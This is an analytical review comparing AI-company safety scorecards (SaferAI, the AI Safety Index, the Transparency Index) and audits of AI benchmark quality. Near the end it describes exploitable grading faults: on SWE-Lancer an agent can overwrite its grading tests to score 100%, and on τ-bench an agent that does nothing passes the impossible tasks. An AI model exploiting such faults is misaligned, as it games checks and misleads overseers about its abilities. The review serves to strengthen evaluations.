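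Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies with their rubric, and they listed six limitations of it. The rubric has no examples of good commitments, so a company graded D might not know what to write instead. Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, which could make scores inconsistent, and few people may have the expertise to judge credibly. The list of criteria is probably incomplete, neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and every criterion counts equally even though some surely matter more.

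### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, replaced broad criteria with narrow, weighted ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used SaferAI's method to grade the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but not kept it.

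The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company looks for hazards, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers security, monitoring and safeguards against misuse. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

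Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks. They excluded research papers and the reports that accompany new models, because those may describe something a company did once and has since stopped doing. Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, then 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

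One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it describes the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI scored 50% because it sets a limit for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

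This criterion is one of three that share 80% of a subsection. The subsection is worth 35% of its dimension, and the dimension is worth 25% of the total:

⅓ × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 2.3%

Meta therefore gets about 1.75 percentage points of its total from this criterion, and Google DeepMind gets about 0.23.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
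| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
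| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on searching for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. This supports the complaint that short lists of hazards miss risks their writers did not foresee. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

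The bottom row of the table shows that an imaginary company that copied the best passage any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better using existing practices, especially in governance, where banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The 54% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of 12 marks on each criterion tends to select marks that the graders set too high.

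Some of the best passages come from companies with low overall scores. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10% overall but 90% for giving its board or a risk committee the final decision. It also scored 90% for promising to retest its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from such companies, but note that a company can more easily publish an ambitious promise when nobody is pressing it to follow through.

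### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than written frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

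The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as whistleblower protection. They gave this evidence to seven experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford.

Each expert graded the domains that suited their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. An A was worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, with an A+ worth 4.3. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

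| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
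| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

Scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade, so a small difference in score can change a grade. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 short of a pass. The Institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but only the C matches how the other scores were converted.

Existential safety was the weakest domain, and no company scored above a D+ in it. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also complained that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it admitted that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

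### When the scorecard changes

The Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, published in December 2025, and added two to the current harms domain. One covers how companies respond to major safety incidents, and the other covers military use of their models.

The new indicators for current harms make the change in OpenAI's grade hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, with a score only 0.02 below the boundary. Current harms counts for a sixth of the total, so if the new indicators lowered OpenAI's score in that domain by just 0.12 points, they account for the lower grade, and OpenAI may have behaved no worse than before. xAI's fall from D to F is too large for this explanation. To keep its D, xAI would have needed about 2.1 more points for current harms, a domain in which it got an F.

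In addition, Trager joined the panel, companies released new models, and xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the Index began. Answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing, and a company that doesn't answer also gives reviewers less evidence in other domains.

To measure how much the new indicators affected the grades, the Institute would have to ask reviewers to grade current harms twice, once with the new indicators and once without. It can't recalculate the grades from the 35 old indicators alone, because reviewers give one grade for a whole domain.

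SaferAI has had a similar problem, because its scores from before and after a change in method are not comparable. Its 2024 ratings used all public documents, while its later set of 65 criteria applies only to frameworks. SaferAI first published results under these criteria in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI now intends to keep its method fixed, which makes it easier to trace a change in score to a change in wording. For example, in its February 2025 draft framework, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the August version, it said that it "may" do so, and its score for sharing information fell.

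### How one company can score 34% and C+

Anthropic ranks first on both scorecards, but it scored 2.66 out of 4.3 on one, or about 62%, nearly twice the 34% it received from SaferAI.

Differences in scope can't fully explain the gap between the two scorecards, even though a company can write a poor framework but do good research. For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, yet its reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, worth at least 2.7. Anthropic had replaced its framework between the two assessments, but that makes the gap more surprising, because one reviewer thought the new version had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening the company's promise to pause.

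The two scorecards differ mainly in the standard they apply. SaferAI's marks are low partly because its criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. Of the 66 percentage points Anthropic lost, about 20 were for commitments that some other company has already made, and the other 46 or so were for commitments that none of the 12 companies has made in full. The Institute's reviewers also had absolute standards, but each had to decide what deserved a B, and they may have been reluctant to give the best available framework a D.

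The 34% and the C+ therefore mean little without their scales. A score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic has removed a third of the risk or is a third of the way to being safe.

The rankings agree better. Five companies appear in both scorecards, and both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's results. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments, since other scorecards also give credit for research and for reports on individual models.

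This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute's reviewers saw SaferAI's evidence. It is still reasonable to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger written policies than xAI.

A ranking is enough for a customer choosing between these companies or an engineer deciding where to work, but it can't show a regulator whether even the best company is careful enough. The grades also don't measure how much danger a company creates. Cohere came last in SaferAI's study, but Anthropic's models are far more capable and so could do more harm.

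### Awarding points for disclosure

Graders have less to argue about if each item is worth one point or nothing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, gives companies points this way for disclosing specific facts about their models. One point is for naming the program that collects training data from the web and explaining how a website can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and describes how it follows websites' instructions. Anthropic scored zero on the next indicator, which concerns the use of customers' data in training.

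*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies. Its team asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others. The team then sent all 13 their initial scores and considered their replies before settling the final ones. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history.

A company that discloses nearly everything on the list, as IBM does, makes it easier for outsiders to find problems, but the practices it discloses may be good or terrible. The Index is presented only as a measure of transparency, so readers who treat it as a safety ranking are mistaken.

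Yes/no items also still require some judgement, because graders have to decide how much detail counts as disclosure. A company that barely qualifies gets the same point as one that publishes a thorough account. SaferAI's seven marks can separate these two companies, but graders must then agree whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

### Promises and practice

A company can score well for promises it does not keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests despite a commitment to share such results. They say they chose practices that companies ought to document in public, so a low score is a fair judgement of the document even if the company does better in private. That is a good defence of low scores but not of high ones, and they accept that only an independent audit could show which companies keep their promises.

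The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. The Index can detect some of this gap because it also uses news reports and companies' records. For example, its 2026 reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee can say. However, most misconduct never reaches the news, and the Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

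The law may now make written promises more reliable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. But the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer would prefer "we may notify the authorities" to "we will notify them within a day", while SaferAI's graders would score the second higher. Stelling and colleagues answer that exposure to liability is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide, but a company that cares more about fines than grades will still choose the vaguer wording.

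A company's safety commitments may be inadequate even if it keeps them. SaferAI's criteria mostly concern whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company can earn marks for clear capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who know little about AI. Stelling and colleagues admit this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards perform.

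The rubric by Alaga and colleagues comes closer to assessing what matters, because its credibility criterion is about whether the measures would reduce risk, but this is much harder to grade. Two graders can easily agree that a framework mentions outside audits and still disagree completely about whether those audits would catch any problems.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Security scores can depend more on what a company discloses than on how safe it is. Amazon scored 74% for containment measures, which protect a model from theft, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it claimed only to have "appropriate information security standards". Amazon's security may well be better, but a company with superb security that it kept secret would also have scored zero. For this reason, the Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect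 their models from theft, so its scores leave out something important.

A company can partly solve this problem by letting an outside auditor inspect its security and publish only the conclusion. Under SaferAI's scoring, strong independent verification can replace a detailed public description on some criteria.

Emphasizing voluntary documents may also be unfair to Chinese companies, which operate under more binding rules and publish fewer policies. The Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and lets them decide how much credit compliance deserves. It reports that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect those regulations. This approach is better than ignoring the law, but one reviewer might treat a legal duty as equal to a voluntary commitment while another gives it no credit.

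### Disagreement between graders

Neither SaferAI nor the Institute reports a figure for inter-rater agreement. At SaferAI, one researcher marked three of the dimensions, another marked governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. The team then discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. This probably removed some mistakes, but the reviewers saw the original marks and may have been influenced by them. Their consensus therefore doesn't show how closely independent graders would agree.

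Random errors matter less for the total than for a single criterion, because they partly cancel out. Suppose marks are typically wrong by 15 percentage points, the errors are unrelated, and the 65 criteria have equal weight. The total would typically be wrong by about 2 points (15 divided by the square root of 65). Unequal weights would make the error somewhat larger. On these assumptions, random error could explain Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but not its 14-point lead over Google DeepMind. Errors that always favour the same company, such as those caused by a preference for long documents, would not cancel out.

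Google DeepMind's total was roughly 0.9 percentage points below Meta's, a gap that one judgement could account for. The graders gave Google DeepMind 10% for its statement of acceptable risk. If they had given it 50%, its total would have risen by about that much.

SaferAI publishes the reason and supporting quotations for all 780 marks (12 companies on 65 criteria), so a reader who doubts a mark can check it. The Institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it also means readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose A and half chose F.

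The reviewers' comments show some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. If four people grade a domain and one of them raises Anthropic's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by about 0.04, enough for a B-. The Institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

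### Who chooses the weights

SaferAI's weights reflect its researchers' view of what matters, and which company ranks first depends on them. Moving five percentage points of weight from governance to risk identification would leave Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 33%, and moving any more would put OpenAI ahead. It therefore makes sense to treat the two companies as equal.

Anthropic's lead in the Index is more robust. It has the highest score in five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, where both got a C+. Almost any weighting of the domains would therefore keep Anthropic first. The weights inside a domain are a bigger worry, because each reviewer chooses their own and doesn't have to disclose them. The Institute acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgement and treating companies consistently.

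The new indicator for military use illustrates the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence work, but the Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic. They criticised the company over a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school, even though it had lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The criticism may be fair, but a consistent comparison would apply the same standard to every company with similar contracts.

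### Assessors with a cause

Military use also raises the question of whose values the grades reflect. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the panel's view of these policies is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that proposal and still take great care with its models. The Institute also uses the report to argue that companies should honour their promises to pause, whatever their competitors do.

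In the Institute's defence, it leaves the grading to outside experts, chosen partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Some of them have strong public views. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". But excluding everyone with opinions about AI safety would mostly leave people who had not thought about it. A better safeguard would be to include some experts who doubt that AI poses an existential risk, and to report whether their grades differ.

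SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of 12, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 may have scored well because the advice was good, but advice from its future graders was also likely to match their criteria. An outside group should have graded that framework.

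### Whether grades change companies

Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top", as companies competed to look responsible. Stelling and colleagues go further, writing that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation. Judging by their titles, none of the four works they cite is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social reputation attracts employees, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and the fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents.

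Recent evidence that scorecards change companies' behavior is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Index after publishing a fuller framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated theirs. But the Institute notes that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, which could explain the updates even if the grades had no effect. Over the same period, the grades did not prevent Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their promises to pause, although both scorecards give credit for such promises.

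The companies do take some notice of these scorecards. Most of the changes the Transparency Index's team made to its scores in the final months followed discussions with the companies being graded. But a company can raise its score this way without changing its practices, by pointing out a document the graders missed.

SaferAI is well placed to test whether grading changes companies' practices, because it gives every company specific suggestions for each criterion. Its next study could compare how often companies adopted these suggestions with how often they made equally easy improvements that nobody had suggested. If companies mostly adopted the suggestions, even where no new law required it, that would be decent evidence that grading works.

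## Systematic reviews of AI benchmarks

Most frameworks for assessing AI models rely on existing benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues use five to test visual reasoning, ADeLe takes all its questions from 20, and the AI Safety Index includes safety benchmark results in its evidence about companies. A faulty benchmark therefore distorts the score on every dimension that depends on it. Several groups have reviewed large numbers of benchmarks to find out what faults they have and how common those faults are.

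### Counting the faults

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed count, starting with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, excluded most of these based on their titles and abstracts, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522.

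The researchers checked the automatic step by sorting 50 papers by hand. GPT-4o mini had kept eight of the nine relevant ones, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without presenting them at a conference.

For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

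| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% measured something whose definition is contested, such as harmlessness. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

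Many designers also used convenience sampling, choosing questions because they were easy to get. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that people can manage by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can cope with larger ones. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common convenience sampling is. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%.

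Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when models train on the test questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
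8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and ask designers to explain the ones they skip.

### One recommendation applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems that Kim and colleagues also used. Applying the second recommendation, to measure only the intended ability, shows how a benchmark can be faulty in practice.

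GSM8K is meant to test reasoning over several steps. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils each class gets if a school buys 37 boxes of 48 pencils and shares them equally among 24 classes. One model correctly decides to multiply 37 by 48 and divide by 24, but gets 72 instead of 74. Another adds all three numbers together. Both answers are wrong, so both models get zero, although only the second reasoned badly.

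The designers anticipated arithmetic errors and gave their own model a calculator. Other testers may not, so two models' scores could differ because one had a calculator and the other didn't. Bean and colleagues suggest having the model submit the expression 37 × 48 ÷ 24 for the scoring program to evaluate. A model that reasoned correctly but miscalculated would then pass, and one that reasoned incorrectly would still fail. Testing the same models in both formats would also show how many failures were due to arithmetic. If only one in a hundred were, the flaw would hardly matter.

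This change doesn't separate reasoning from reading comprehension, which the designers also mention as a source of difficulty. To separate them, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every question demands, as ADeLe does. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics but want more justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Whether the reviewers agreed

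Two reviewers independently coded each paper in a random sample of 46. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the proportion of papers on which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. Random guessing gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The average over 30 questions was 0.52, but some of the most important questions did much worse.

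| Question | Agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the paper compare models with people? | 80% | 0.61 |
| Is the definition contested? | 49% | 0.32 |
| Do the designers assess their benchmark's validity? | 54% | 0.31 |
| How did they sample the questions? | 38% | 0.12 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 54% | 0.07 |

The last question was yes or no. Two reviewers who each said yes to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time, and the experts agreed less often than that. The 78.2% figure therefore depends heavily on what each reviewer counted as a definition, and it would be unwise to rely on it. The paper doesn't list agreement on whether benchmarks used statistics, but the 16% figure for that is probably more reliable, since checking for error bars is easier than deciding what counts as a definition.

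### Technical faults and bad incentives

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews published criticism of benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. The team started with well-cited critical papers and followed their references and citations to about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Because they included only studies mainly about problems with benchmarks, their review is good for identifying kinds of fault but can't show how common those faults are.

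They describe nine problems, five of which are mainly technical: poor data and documentation, weak construct validity, narrow scope, saturation, and risks that nobody foresaw. One model that appeared to be good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. Other studies found that fairness benchmarks never specified what counted as a stereotype, and that safety tests dealt almost entirely with English.

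Three more problems come from incentives and the way benchmarks become popular. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, so they have little reason to look for weaknesses in a test they do well on. Advice on how to score well circulates online, and developers can choose to report only their best results. A benchmark may also become standard because it appeared alongside a popular model, whether or not it is good. Finally, designers often ignore the people who will use the results. One study found no benchmarks for the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to help with.

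A benchmark's designer can fix a vague definition, but can't stop a company from reporting only the best of its ten results. Contamination can be either kind of problem, because a model may pick up test questions from the web by accident, or a company may deliberately train it on similar ones.

### BetterBench

A year before Bean and colleagues' review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) graded individual benchmarks on 46 criteria. The criteria came from published research and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise.

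The 24 benchmarks they assessed averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether the code is available. The developers of fourteen benchmarks had neither repeated their tests nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and four had scripts that reproduced only some of them. The other three had complete scripts, though Eriksson and colleagues later gave this number as four.

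MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, scored lowest, at 5.5. A benchmark that mentioned every criterion but met none would have scored 5. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored 11.0, yet companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

That difference mostly reflects how well the benchmarks are documented and maintained. Comments in the code count as much toward the total as a definition of the ability being tested. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could game the total by meeting the easy criteria, but reply that a benchmark which meets only those is still better than one that meets none. This is fair, provided that nobody mistakes the total for a measure of validity. They did not assess construct validity, which they thought would take experts in each field, so GPQA's higher score doesn't show that it is a better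 measure of what a model knows.

Reuel and colleagues planned to keep adding benchmarks to an online database, but in September 2026 BetterBench's home page still described the original 24. The criteria have had more influence through other people's work. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* presents them to policymakers, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took many of the benchmarks it assessed from BetterBench's list.

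### How much a fault changes a score

Bean and colleagues found that many designers had not shown that their benchmarks were valid. That does not mean the benchmarks are invalid, because a test can work well even if its designer never explained why. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than this finding, citing the review's figures and concluding that poor evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues also go further on their own web page, where they write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

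The same fault can also be serious in one benchmark and trivial in another. Suppose two models score 84% and 80%, and the designer reports no uncertainty. If the results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/n + 0.80 × 0.20/n)

where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions the margin is 7.5 points, so the four-point lead means little. With 5,000 it is 1.5 points, and the lead is almost certainly more than luck. A reviewer would mark both benchmarks down equally. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the 16% figure does not imply that all the reported differences between models are noise.

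Finding out how much a fault matters takes an experiment, such as removing the X-rays with chest drains. In another experiment in 2023, testers gave GPT-4 easy programming problems from a contest website. It regularly solved those published before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones. This result is much stronger evidence of contamination than a note that the designers failed to check for it. Researchers have also corrected some faulty tests of AI agents and measured how the scores changed.

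Such experiments would be easier if developers published models' answers to individual questions, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes. Anyone who found faulty questions could then remove them and recalculate every model's score without rerunning the models.

### Whether the new checklists work

Critics usually respond to flawed benchmarks by proposing another checklist. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) has 55 items for programming benchmarks, ranging from repeating experiments to using distinguishable colours in charts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) adds a framework for medical benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 remedies.

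These criteria come mostly from published advice and expert judgement, and few have undergone the kind of test their authors want benchmarks to pass. Reuel and colleagues checked that BetterBench met its own criteria where they applied, which shows only that it is self-consistent. McGregor and colleagues score each remedy by estimating how much it reduces a risk. Limiting how often developers can run a test is worth about 0.56 points, because they rate the risk at 0.8 and guess that the limit makes it 70% less likely. When five of them separately assessed one benchmark, their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

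*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those justified the levels. One of the paper's ten recommendations is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users make such requests. This is sensible, but the paper's own example applies it incorrectly. The example lists a refusal rate of 80.6% for violence and extremism, which make up 0.79% of real queries, and 84.8% for sexual content, which makes up 5.93%. The formula gives 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content. The paper prints 1.15% and 0.12%, apparently because it swapped the two prevalence figures, and so wrongly puts violence first.

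*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested some common advice by examining 60 benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the point where the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart. Nearly half were saturated. Expert-built benchmarks resisted saturation better, but private test questions seemed to make little difference. This is weak evidence against private questions, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. The comparison by how people wrote the questions is also hard to interpret, because the groups of benchmarks differed in age and older benchmarks are more often saturated.

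Their count of saturated benchmarks also depends on an unusual way of calculating the margin of error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. With all 1,000 questions, the gap is about three standard errors, so their saturation index is almost 0. Counting them as only 32 raises the index to 0.75, which they class as high. When they compared the two methods, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their ranking changed little.

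Another approach is to judge benchmarks by their results instead of their documentation. *Benchmark^2* (2026) checks whether a benchmark ranks models in much the same order as others in its field. This would expose a test that produces mostly noise, but a good test of something the others miss would also score poorly, and a group of benchmarks with the same fault would score well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree between tests of the same construct and diverge between tests of different constructs. This method helps detect noise and overlap, but it also cannot detect a fault that the whole group shares.

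Researchers could test a checklist directly by checking whether benchmarks that score well on it better predict how models perform in real use. If they don't, designers could stop spending time on it. Companies may have the data for this test, because they already collect evidence of real use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations and relied instead on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of real use and feedback from users. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the answers suggest that some companies would still make safety decisions without published benchmarks even if every designer followed the checklists.

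## Studies of what happens when people use checklists

A checklist can improve the work it covers, but people can also complete one without improving anything. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies practise "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. Of these studies, 106 used mainly interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what practitioners think of checklists and similar tools, but much less about whether the tools improve AI systems.

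### Re-scoring benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Test designers must build a small working environment and decide whether the agent did the job, and they can easily get either part wrong.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items. Ten cover task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. These include checking whether the agent can access the answers and whether data remains from an earlier task. Twenty cover outcome validity, which means that the benchmark passes an agent if and only if it really completed the task. Only some of these apply to any one benchmark. For example, the item on handling the word "not" applies to graders that search an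 agent's reply for a phrase. The other 13 cover reporting, such as whether the designers publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

τ-bench shows why that last item is on the checklist. In one of its tasks, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a flight and refund the ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. τ-bench grades the task by checking whether the airline's database is in the right state at the end. Because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, an agent that never looks anything up or replies to the customer also passes.

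Impossible tasks like this make up 38% of the airline section. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38%, but that is the most the fault could add to a real agent's score, since a real agent may refuse for the right reason. For example, if an agent scored 60% and passed every impossible task by giving up, it solved only 22 of every 62 possible tasks, or 35%. A designer could fix the fault by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal.

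Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows how much some of the faults matter, along with results for CVE-Bench, which they examined separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | An agent can get 100% without doing any of the work |
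| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing gets 38% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | An attack command counts even if it never runs | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the designers wrote the tests | 28 points too low |
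| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
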